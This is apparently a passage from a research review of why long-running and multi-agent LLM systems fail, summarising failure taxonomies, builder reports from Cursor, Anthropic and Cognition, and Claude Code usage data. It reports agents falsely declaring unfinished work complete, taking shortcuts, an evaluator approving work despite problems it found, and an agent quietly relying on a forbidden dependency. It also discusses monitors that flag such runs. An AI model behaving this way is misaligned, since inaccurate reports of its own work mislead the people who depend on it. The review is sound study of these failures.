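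Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent systems, including MetaGPT, ChatDev and Magentic-One. Human experts first read about 150 runs and named the failures they found, without a fixed list of categories. They then labelled some of the same runs separately and revised the definitions where they disagreed, eventually reaching an agreement of κ = 0.88. A language model used the definitions to label a larger set of runs, and its agreement with the human experts was κ = 0.77.

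| Group | Failure | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's instructions | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the agent's assigned role | 1.5% |
| Coordination between agents | Acting against the agent's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Wandering off the task | 7.4% |
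| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation without reason | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Checking | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

The two labels closest to drift, disobeying the task and wandering off it, make up about 19% of the total. But some of those cases may be wrong guesses about what the user wanted. When Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, it wrote a program with a short, fixed list of words. This could count as a guess, since the prompt hadn't ruled out a fixed list. They then asked for a game without a fixed word bank, and ChatDev broke that instruction by using one again.

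Agents also failed to ask each other for information. In one run, a phone agent had information on what kind of username a login required but didn't pass it to the supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask for it. The supervisor gave up after several failed logins.

Almost a quarter of the labels concern inadequate checking of the work or stopping too early, even though some of these systems had agents assigned to review it. ChatDev's reviewers, for example, approved a chess program that ran but didn't properly follow the rules of chess.

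Cemri and colleagues then tried to repair ChatDev without changing its model. They rewrote the agents' roles so that only the senior agent in a conversation could end it, which raised success on 32 small programming tasks from 25.0% (8 programs) to 34.4% (11). In another version, they let the work go back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer approved it or the system reached a limit, which raised success to 40.6% (13). These differences are small, and the extra rounds of revision probably used more compute.

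Results were mixed for AG2, which Cemri and colleagues tested on school maths problems. Better prompts raised its accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but giving the agents more specialised roles produced no clear gain with one of the two models tested. These repairs are still better evidence about causes than the labels on failed runs, because the researchers changed the system and measured the result.

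A label alone doesn't show that the behaviour caused the failure, since Cemri and colleagues found the same kinds of behaviour in successful runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so its labels can't show how often agents miscommunicate and still succeed. It allows several labels per run because the causes often interact.

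The categories also don't fit every system. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied them to teams that estimate probabilities. One team failed by seeking consensus and settling on a value in the middle, which didn't fit any single category.

The shares in the table are now mainly of historical interest, because fixed-role systems like ChatDev and MetaGPT are no longer typical. Repeated steps could be much rarer in a current product, or a newer kind of failure could have replaced them.

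### Making tasks longer on purpose

Cemri and colleagues used existing tasks without changing them, so their data can't show what happens when the same kind of task gets longer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks in two ways. *Depth extension* adds necessary steps, such as checking a file's permissions before editing it. *Breadth extension* joins several separate tasks into one job. They measured a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions needed to complete it, so an agent's repeated actions don't add to the length.

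GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted tasks on websites, in an operating system, in databases and with simulated robot arms. In all four areas, success rates fell as the tasks got longer, often slowly at first and then sharply. In the robot tasks, GPT-5 mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% at longer ones. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 4%.

Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven categories. They consider three of them largely specific to long tasks:

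- **catastrophic forgetting**, when an agent stops applying a rule that is still in its context window;
- **memory limitation**, when the harness has cut or summarised away something the agent needs;
- **history error accumulation**, when an agent builds on an earlier mistake.

The other four are problems with the environment, the instructions, the agent's assumptions and its planning. They also occur in short tasks but often get worse in longer ones.

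One type of instruction failure is *partial understanding*, in which an agent gets the main action right but misses a word that changes it. For example, a robot told to put a block in the "mismatching" bowl puts it in the bowl of the same colour. An agent can make this mistake on its first action, before it has a long record to distract it. Reminding it of the goal wouldn't help unless the reminder included the word it had missed.

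The same example shows how uncertain the labels are. Wang and colleagues also use the mismatching bowl to illustrate false assumptions, reasoning that the agent assumes it has the more common matching task. Both explanations fit, and the record doesn't show which is right.

Two experts who separately labelled 40 failed runs reached a κ of 0.61, well below the agreement in Cemri and colleagues' study. A language model then labelled 40 failures and reached a κ of 0.84 with one human annotator. The model may have learned to apply the categories the way that annotator did, so its higher score doesn't mean its labels are more accurate than the experts'.

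That model helped label 1,995 failures from 3,132 runs. More than half were planning errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures, including forgetting, become the main kinds of failure as tasks get longer. Success clearly falls with length, but the evidence that the mix of failures changes is weak, because they break failures down by area and model, not by length.

Forgetting also seems to have been rare. Memory limitation, forgetting and false assumptions together made up 20.8% of GPT-5 mini's failures, and memory limitation alone made up 18.3%, which leaves at most 2.5% for forgetting. The same subtraction gives at most 4.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The paper's totals don't quite agree, though, since one chart puts the three categories at 27.5% of all failures, while the figures for the two models imply about 15%.

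Planning errors made up 95% of failures in the robot tasks, partly because the agent had to write its whole plan before the robot moved. It had no chance to forget a rule halfway through or react to a dropped block. These runs show that longer plans are harder to write, but not that agents drift while carrying them out.

Reading individual runs can reveal behaviour that a score doesn't show. In one run, an agent was counting the word "error" in a set of log files. It found eight lines where it expected seven, opened the file to see why, and then switched to counting the files in an unrelated system folder. Wang and colleagues labelled this run error accumulation, but two of their other published examples also end with an agent switching to files in that folder. This suggests a common cause that the label doesn't help to find, possibly something in the prompt or the way they built the tasks.

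### Fixes that agents found and then lost

Annotation can be more objective in software repair, because researchers can compare each edit with a known correct fix. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 16,758 runs by seven models in three harnesses. (This group is not the one that compared five ways to organize a team.) In two of the harnesses, 60% to 69% of the stronger models' failures came after the agent had found and edited the right functions, so finding the right place in the code was not the main obstacle.

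Kim and colleagues examined 914 failures of this kind in one harness. They classified 39.7% as *coherence collapse*, in which an agent reaches the right code but then abandons or damages its own progress. In 266 of these runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times but kept none of those edits. In the other 97, it wrote something close to the correct fix and later overwrote or broke it.

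In five of those 97 runs, the agent wrote exactly the reference fix and then destroyed it. All five lost versions passed the tests when Kim and colleagues submitted them. Final scores alone would not distinguish these runs from those in which the agent never solved the problem.

Coherence collapse was more common in longer runs, rising from 21.7% of failures in the shortest quarter to 63.7% in the longest. Almost all of this increase came from repeated edits that didn't survive. Part of the increase follows from the definition, since a run needs at least three edits to qualify. Harder bugs may also cause both long runs and failed edits. Damage to a nearly correct fix was about equally common at every length, so a long record doesn't seem to be its main cause.

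These labels were fairly reliable. A second author applied the same rules to 100 failures, and agreement (κ) was 0.80 for the three broadest categories and 0.68 for the full set. But losing a correct fix isn't necessarily drift, because the agent may not have identified the fix as correct and may have overwritten it while trying to satisfy the instructions.

A harness could save a version whenever the tests pass and return to it if later edits make things worse. Kim and colleagues' five recovered fixes, out of 914 failures, show that this could work in principle. But their recovery relied on the benchmark's own tests to confirm the fix, and an agent with weaker tests might save a bad version.

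In another experiment, GPT-5 received guidance while it worked. When it opened a file that at least three of six other models had also opened, the harness sent a message saying the file was relevant. Success rose from 66% to 69% on 500 tasks, which could be chance (p = 0.08). About half of the messages pointed to files that the correct fix didn't change, and GPT-5 failed 24 tasks it had previously solved. A manager model that confidently confirms the wrong direction could do similar harm.

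### Warning signs

An agent sometimes states a conflict in writing and then acts without resolving it. Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) studied such runs in *Strained Coherence*. In one, the agent had to work out from data which variables influence which, and was told that nothing influences variable U. Its analysis produced two links pointing to U. The agent wrote that this "contradicts the constraint", then reversed the links without asking whether the data or the analysis might be at fault.

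The calendar worker would show strained coherence if it wrote that its clean-up job conflicted with the rule about loan records and then ran the job anyway. Repeating the rule might do little good, since the agent has just stated it. The term doesn't cover an agent that never notices the conflict, or one that admits it is unsure, explains why one option is best, and takes it.

Pandya and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for this pattern in 44 runs by a Qwen model. It flagged 16 runs, and 15 of them failed, compared with 13 of the 28 it didn't flag. In 43 runs by a Gemma model, 75% of the flagged runs and 55% of the others failed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thirteen of the Gemma runs contained no written reasoning, so Claude could not flag them.

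Counting words such as "but", "however" and "wait" is a much simpler method, and it separated failed Qwen runs from successful ones about as well as the model did. Pandya and colleagues split the runs into those with many such words and those with few, and the two groups' failure rates differed by 51 percentage points, compared with 47 for the model's flags. When each method selected 16 runs, 15 of the model's selections and 14 of the word count's had failed. Unlike the word count, the model also quotes the conflict and the action that followed, which gives a manager or a person something specific to check.

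No human checked whether the flagged passages fit the definition, so the model may partly be detecting hard tasks or long deliberation. The flags also came late. In the flagged Qwen runs that failed, the first flag appeared a median of 84% of the way through, with about nine steps left. That could be early enough to stop an agent from submitting bad work, but the agent would already have done most of the work.

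Even this overstates how much warning a manager would get, because the model read each whole run before flagging anything. An early remark about a missing file can look like a warning sign to a reader who knows the agent never found the file. A fair test would show the model the record only up to each step, ask it whether to intervene, and count both the false alarms and the failures it caught.

### Finding the step that mattered

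In the earlier example of the loan-records rule, the booking site lost a member's old loans through an incomplete brief, a clean-up job and a changed test. An annotator could label this as withheld information, a bad plan or poor checking. Correcting any one of these steps might have saved the loans, so there is no single right answer about which one caused the failure.

Language models are poor at finding the step where a run went wrong. Pandya and colleagues review two benchmarks that test this. On Who&When, which uses failures of multi-agent systems, even frontier reasoning models identified the right step less than 10% of the time. On TRAIL, which contains 841 human-labelled errors in 148 records, the best models both located and classified errors correctly about 11% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a manager model that detects a failed run may still send the wrong worker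 back to fix it.

*Counterfactual replay* is a more direct test. Researchers return to a suspected step, correct it, and let the run continue. If the run succeeds, that step may have been decisive. But agents don't behave the same way every time, so the replay might have succeeded without the correction, and one success shows very little. If the booking site survives in nine of ten replays with a corrected brief and in four of ten with the original, the brief probably mattered.

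Some failures may have no decisive step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) starts from the view that one early error can compound through many later steps, but the tool-call results in *Capable but Unreliable* pointed to a gradual build-up. Both patterns probably occur, and an annotator who has to choose one step will name one even when the failure was gradual.

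Researchers have annotated few very long runs. *Locating Hidden Failures* gathered 2,518 records partly because earlier work had concentrated on short and medium-length tasks. Its runs still average only 10 to 33 steps, depending on the benchmark, and the longest has 200. An agent that works on a project for several days may take thousands of steps.

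## Reports from builders who let agents run for days or weeks

Companies that build agents have published accounts of much longer runs than those researchers have annotated. In one week-long project, agents made about 10 million tool calls. Builders can follow a project from start to finish and report what went wrong and what they changed. But they usually change several things at once, so their accounts are better evidence of which problems come up at this scale than of which changes fixed them.

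### How Cursor arrived at planners and workers

Wilson Lin, an engineer at the coding company Cursor, wanted to see whether agents could write a web browser from scratch. Lin published the first results in January 2026 in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. A month later, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* described the early failures and redesigns in more detail.

He began with a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote a plan and then got repeated prompts to keep going. It wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing and often reported success when the browser was far from finished.

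In the first real team, all agents had equal status. They used a shared file to see what others were doing, claim tasks and report progress, and had to lock the file before changing it. Agents held locks too long, failed to release them, or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three would have, or one to three according to the later account.

Cursor then dropped the locks and rejected an agent's update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but with nobody in charge, agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the team worked for long periods without making progress. Srinivasan and colleagues saw something similar in their sepsis teams, where each agent stuck to its own part.

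Next, Cursor separated the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and each worker finished one task without tracking the rest of the project. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. In January, Lin wrote that this had solved most of the coordination problems.

The February account describes an early version with these roles in which everyone had to wait for the slowest worker, and agents that went in a bad direction couldn't correct themselves until the next cycle. So Cursor gave the planning to the lead agent and removed the judge. The lead agent now had to plan, research, assign tasks, review code, merge it and decide when the project was done. It paused at random, stopped launching workers, did the work itself and declared the project finished too early. Lin concluded that it had too many jobs. He gives no counts of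 these failures, but they resemble what he had seen from the single agent at the start.

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole request and writes no code. It can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. Each worker has its own copy of the code and sends the planner that requested the task one report on finished work, concerns and departures from the plan. On the booking site, the calendar worker might have mentioned the clean-up job that deletes old loans in such a report, but it had no reason to list the job as a departure because it had never seen the rule about loan records.

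Cursor also removed an integrator, an agent that checked the other agents' work and resolved conflicts between changes. Hundreds of workers had to wait for it, and they could resolve most conflicts themselves.

Cursor told agents to rewrite their notes often instead of adding to them, and put reminders of the goal in the agents' instructions. Even so, Lin wrote in January that the system still needed periodic fresh starts "to combat drift and tunnel vision", and that some agents ran for far too long. He also found that GPT-5.2 followed instructions better than Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

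### What the browser was worth

The agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Lin told the software developer Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). Nobody could steer the system during a run, only stop it.

Cursor's January post included a video of the browser but no instructions for running it. A pseudonymous developer who tried to build the published code two days later reported that the build failed with 34 errors and that none of the last 100 versions compiled cleanly (embedding-shapes, 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*).

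Lin let small errors through on purpose. When he had required every change to be fully correct, one small mistake could hold up the whole system, and workers left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. He says that agents fixed the small errors quickly and that errors didn't accumulate. The outside check of 100 versions doesn't prove that the browser never worked, because at the system's peak of about 1,000 changes an hour, those versions could cover as little as six minutes. But Cursor hadn't pointed to a version that worked.

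Cursor added build instructions within days, and Willison got the browser running (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Pages were readable and mostly correct, with obvious glitches such as a huge plus sign near Google's search button. JavaScript, which most modern websites need, didn't work yet, and an agent had switched it off. Jonas Nelle, another Cursor engineer, said he wouldn't replace Chrome with the browser (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

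embedding-shapes then built a rival with a single agent. According to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, this took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million lines for Cursor's browser. The comparison isn't fair to Cursor, because a skilled engineer directed the single agent and the result was only a basic page renderer. But it does suggest that the number of lines is a poor measure of progress, and that some human direction can replace a lot of agents.

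Cursor's browser also wasn't written entirely from scratch. The agents used an existing library for part of the page layout, and one added an outside JavaScript engine so that it could continue while other agents wrote the project's own. Lin blamed his instructions, which hadn't listed the parts that agents had to write themselves. In a later run he named the forbidden libraries, which fixed the problem. The agents therefore seem more likely to have misjudged what he wanted than to have drifted, although "from scratch" arguably covered page layout already.

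Lin's instructions had other gaps. Agents told to implement the web's technical specifications spent time on features that few sites use. They also neglected speed until he asked for it explicitly and enforced time limits. A gap does far more harm when hundreds of agents work from the same instructions than when one does, so he recommends spending more time on the instructions before the run.

Lin also found that bans such as "no partial implementations" worked better than reminders to finish. Gamage's experiments suggest the opposite, since models became less likely to obey a ban on bullet points but kept including a required incident number. Cursor's workers get a new task each time, which may keep the ban recent in their context. Lin published no measurements, so it's hard to know how much weight to give his impression.

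Cursor's later runs involved more human review. In one, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed early automated checks but still needed careful review. *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* describes the customer version of Cursor's agents, which writes a plan and waits for the user to approve it. Cursor's reason is that a slightly wrong assumption at the start can make the whole solution wrong.

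Customers reported runs of 25 to 52 hours. Cursor says developers accepted these agents' changes about as often as those of other agents, although the changes were much larger. But users chose which jobs to hand over, and may have chosen ones that suited the agent. In one of Cursor's examples, an agent wrote a 10,000-line change to control network access, and most of the follow-up work was on things the original request hadn't specified.

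*Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, by Lin, Modi and colleagues, reports that in a three-week project with Nvidia, Cursor's system sped up 235 small programs for Nvidia chips by an average of 38%. Speed is easy to measure, so we learn more from this result about how well the agents search and persist than about how well they keep to a complicated brief.

### Sixteen agents without a manager

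Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran a two-week project with no manager model. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026, reports the results. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor) good enough to build Linux.

Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. The agent read the project's notes and picked a task, usually the most obvious next one. It claimed the task by adding a text file with the task's name to the shared project. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' and deleted the file.

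Locks had failed at Cursor, possibly because all the agents had to lock the same file. In Carlini's system, each task had its own lock, so an agent could move on to another task instead of waiting. The two projects also used different models and different numbers of agents, and neither tested the lock design separately.

Carlini used tests for much of what a manager would otherwise do. He put most of his effort into them, because an agent will solve the wrong problem if the tests reward it. Near the end, agents began to break old features whenever they added new ones, so he set up automatic checks to block such changes. Lin, who ran hundreds of agents, had decided against strict checks. They probably caused less waiting with Carlini's 16 agents.

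Carlini also designed the tests around the model's weaknesses. The tests printed only a few lines, to save space in the context window. Agents could run just a 1% or 10% sample of the tests, because when left alone they would spend hours running tests instead of making progress.

This worked well while there were many separate tests to fix. But building Linux was a single large job, and all 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the bug had to involve the files in that selection, and further tests could narrow it down. This let different agents work on bugs in different files.

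The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler builds a working Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Chris Lattner, who has led the development of several widely used compilers, reviewed the code and called it "a competent textbook implementation", in a passage Willison quotes in *The Claude C Compiler*.

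The compiler also has limits. The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off, and late in the project new features and fixes kept breaking existing features. For one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, the agents' compiler calls GCC, which Carlini describes as cheating, because their own code was nearly twice the permitted size. Opus couldn't produce code that fit, so the cause was a lack of ability more than drift, but a user who had asked for no outside dependencies would still want to know that the compiler relies on GCC.

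Carlini had used the same project to test earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5 could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. This comparison is more useful than most builders provide because the task stayed the same, although he doesn't say whether the harness did.

Parallel agents can evidently work for two weeks without a manager model if they have very good tests. But Carlini did part of a manager's job himself. He assigned some agents to remove duplicate code, improve performance or write documentation, and he redesigned the tests when the team got stuck.

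### Planner, builder and evaluator

Most people who want an app don't already have tests for it. In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness that writes both the specification and the checks for an app. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a builder writes the code, and an evaluator uses the finished app as a customer would.

In the first version, which used Opus 4.5, the builder worked on one feature at a time. Before each feature, the builder and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. The evaluator then clicked through the app to check it against the agreement. If any score fell below a set minimum, the builder had to try again.

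Anthropic tested this with a one-sentence request for a program to make simple video games. A single agent produced a program that looked right, but its games didn't respond to the controls. In the full harness, the planner wrote a specification with 16 features, and the resulting games were playable by Anthropic's engineer, with some bugs. The full harness cost over 20 times as much as the single agent. Anthropic ran each setup only once, and the costs differed greatly, so the comparison can't show that the roles themselves caused the improvement.

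The evaluator needed a lot of human help before it was useful. In early runs it found real problems, then decided they didn't matter and approved the work. The engineer read its logs for judgments he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, and he needed several rounds before he found its grading reasonable. Adding an untuned reviewer to a team might therefore achieve little, which fits the poor results of the untrained supervisor that Shen and colleagues tested.

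Newer models made parts of the harness unnecessary. Opus 4.5 had already removed the need for fresh starts. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into single features, and the builder still worked coherently for over two hours. The evaluator checked the app at the end instead of after every feature. Anthropic found that for jobs the new model could do reliably alone, the evaluator added cost without much benefit.

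The evaluator was still useful on harder jobs. In a four-hour run that cost $124, the harness built a music production program. It found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline, and that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The harness also kept the planner, because without it the builder started work immediately and made an app with fewer features.

An Anthropic engineer first tried to simplify the harness by removing too much at once, and he couldn't tell which parts mattered. He then removed one part at a time. This is closer to an experiment than what most builders do, although he judged the results himself.

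A planner that turns one sentence into a long specification has to make many decisions the user never mentioned. If it specified a thirty-day loan period for the booking site, the evaluator would confirm that the site enforces thirty days, even if the volunteer wanted a different period.

### A shop manager with the same weaknesses as its worker

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. In this first phase of *Project Vend*, Claudius ran the shop alone for about a month. It lost money, partly because it gave discounts and free items to almost anyone who asked.

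In the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), described in a December report, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager called Seymour Cash, which was supposed to set sales targets and stop the giveaways. It told Claudius that all financial decisions needed the manager's approval, and banned any price with a margin below 50%.

Discounts fell by about 80%, which on its own would have suggested that the manager was doing its job. The number of free items also fell by half. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop more per sale than a discount.

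The manager also had trouble staying on task. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had messaged each other all night about "eternal transcendence". Firmer instructions eventually stopped this.

The shop did start to make money in this phase, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the manager. Anthropic had also switched Claudius to newer models and given it better tools for research and for tracking stock and customers. By then, employees were less interested in tricking Claudius. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check both price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting either. A second worker that made only custom merchandise also did well, perhaps because its job was clearly separate.

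Anthropic attributes the manager's failures partly to both agents running on the same model and sharing the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent saw a problem until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Banu's calculation of a manager's value assumes that the manager catches every kind of error at the same rate, which clearly wouldn't hold here.

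A company has little reason to exaggerate its own model's failure, so this report is more convincing than a success story would be. But it covers only one shop, whose customers often tried to trick the agents. Andon Labs has kept the basic structure in its later businesses. Fortune (2026) reports that each has a lead agent acting as chief executive and other agents for purchasing, customer messages and deliveries, but it doesn't compare this setup with one that has no manager.

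### The case against several agents writing at once

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued in June 2025 that most developers shouldn't build teams of agents. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines a manager that splits the job of building a copy of the game Flappy Bird between two workers. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario, and the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in the original. Both have misunderstood the task, and a final agent has to combine their work.

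Giving both workers the original request helps, but it may leave out important details from the manager's conversation with the user or from files the manager opened while planning. Yan therefore recommends sharing the full record of what earlier agents did. Even the full record isn't enough for agents that work at the same time, because neither can see the decisions the other is making.

Every action contains small decisions that nobody wrote down. The volunteer asked for reservations by the day, for example, but the worker on the calendar might treat a day as ending when the library closes, while the worker on the loans table treats it as 24 hours. Both follow their instructions, and each part passes its own tests. No brief could list all such choices, so Yan preferred one agent that does everything in sequence. For very long jobs, he suggested a separate model to compress the record, but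 warned that this is hard to get right.

The next day, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reported an apparently opposite result. In this system, a lead agent plans a search and starts several workers that search the web at the same time. With Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Sonnet 4 as workers, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone in Anthropic's own tests. When asked for the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team found the answer, but the single agent searched one by one and was too slow.

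Much of that gain may come from extra computing. Anthropic reports that its teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents about four times as many. On a separate test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the differences in performance. Anthropic says teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. When Tran and Kiela gave teams and single agents the same token budget, the teams mostly lost their advantage.

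The research system also had the problem Yan described. When the lead agent gave a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one worker studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others repeated each other's searches on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each worker a goal, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

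The two companies disagreed less than their titles suggest. Anthropic's workers only gathered information, so two of them could waste effort but couldn't write incompatible code. Anthropic also wrote that most coding has fewer parts that can be done in parallel than research does. Yan saw a benefit in Claude Code's use of helpers that only answered questions.

Ten months later, Yan (2026) revised the argument in *Multi-Agents*. Cognition now uses several agents on one task, but usually lets only one of them change the code. A separate reviewer, which starts without the coder's record, finds an average of two bugs in each change that Devin submits, and Cognition classes 58% of these bugs as severe. The coder then has to compare the reviewer's comments with the user's instructions, or it may disobey the user, do work nobody asked for, or get stuck in a loop with the reviewer.

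Cognition also has managers that assign parts of a larger project to other Devins, and Yan describes three recurring faults. Managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well. They assumed workers had information that only the manager had. And workers didn't pass on discoveries that other workers needed unless Cognition specifically built this in. The second fault is why the loan-records rule didn't reach the calendar worker.

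Cursor's browser is a partial counterexample to Yan's original claim, since hundreds of agents changed the same code and Lin says most changes didn't conflict. But version control detects a conflict only when two agents edit the same lines. It wouldn't have detected one when an agent added an outside JavaScript engine while others were writing their own, which is the kind of incompatible decision Yan had in mind.

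Yan also criticises the browser and compiler as demonstrations because, unlike most software, they have a simple, checkable standard of success. Tens of thousands of existing pages and test programs show what a browser or compiler should do. Nothing comparable exists for a tool library's booking site, where only the volunteer can decide how long a loan should last.

The scale of these projects is real, and outsiders have confirmed that the browser runs and that the compiler is competent work. But the companies chose which runs to publish, and they don't report how many similar projects failed. None of them ran the same long project several times with and without a manager, or counted how often agents broke a standing instruction. All three also sell what they describe. A design that uses 15 times as many tokens is good for Anthropic's revenue, and Cognition recommended the principles on which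 it had built its own tools. The failures they admit to are probably the most reliable part of their accounts, especially where different companies report the same one. Cursor and Anthropic both found agents that declared unfinished work complete, and Anthropic and Cognition both found managers whose briefs left out what workers needed.

### Two developers working alone

Independent developers have less to sell, but their evidence is also more limited. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes the set-up used by Oskar Groth, who makes Mac apps. Each product or area of work has its own manager, and another manager above them sends him a daily list of decisions he needs to make. He first ran managers in OpenAI's Codex and often had to step in and talk to the workers himself. When he moved the same arrangement to Claude Opus 5.5, weekly changes to his main app rose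 from 82 in late September to 1,516 in early October. He credits the new model, but he was also learning to use the system, and the number of changes is weak evidence of whether the app got better.

*I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a more cautious arrangement. Five times a day, a manager model starts work on Holloran's eight software projects and gives each task to a worker with a short brief and a fresh copy of the code. A stronger model reviews the changes without seeing the worker's reasoning, and Holloran approves every change before it is merged. In one run in November, the agents proposed 36 changes and he accepted 33 within a few hours.

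The manager also writes a note whenever something breaks in an interesting way. After five months it had 98 notes, some of which corrected earlier ones.

Holloran's manager model has instructions not to guess at decisions that are his to make. It records each question in a file under a reference number and marks the work that depends on the answer as blocked.

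## What usage records show about questions, interruptions and human attention

Holloran's file collects questions from eight projects for one person to answer. Companies that sell agents can see similar exchanges across hundreds of thousands of sessions. Their records cover ordinary work, where the person answering has other things to do and no researcher has removed a detail from the task.

### How long Claude Code works before it stops

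Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish, and a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers built, which Anthropic can only examine one call at a time.

In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Because the increase was steady and didn't jump with each new model, Anthropic thinks users' growing trust, harder tasks and improvements to the product may all have contributed.

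In these records, therefore, people mostly give an agent small jobs and look at the results within a minute. Very few turns resemble a project that runs overnight. Turn length is also a rough measure of independence, because a faster model or several workers in parallel can finish the same job in a shorter turn.

People approve fewer actions as they gain experience. New users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that users rarely need to interrupt when they approve every action, but have to step in when they let the agent run and it goes wrong.

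This is plausible, though the records allow other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, and some beginners may have kept the default setting, which requires approval for each action. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the tool more from the start. In any case, the volunteer could approve every command the calendar worker runs without learning that the page assumes a thirty-day loan.

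People were less involved in complex work. In the customers' data, a human had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that labelled the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Results apparently didn't get worse as staff stepped in less often. But the models and the product were improving over the same months, so this doesn't show that fewer interventions are better.

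### Why Claude stops and why people interrupt

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by their cause. The most common reasons were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted Claude | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other data for a diagnosis | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
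| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most of the experiments on asking studied vague or incomplete requests, which account for only 13% of the stops here. The largest category, a choice between approaches, could include very different questions. An agent might ask the volunteer whether members or staff will make the reservations, which only she knows, or which programming framework to use, which the agent may be better able to decide.

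Interruptions don't measure the agent's mistakes either, since in at least 14% of cases people stopped Claude because they had what they needed or wanted to take over. The largest category combines missing context with corrections, so it includes both agents that never had a fact and agents that had it but didn't use it. Only the second kind of failure is drift, and these records don't include a rate for it. The reasons in the table cover only about two-thirds of all interruptions.

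Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, Claude also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

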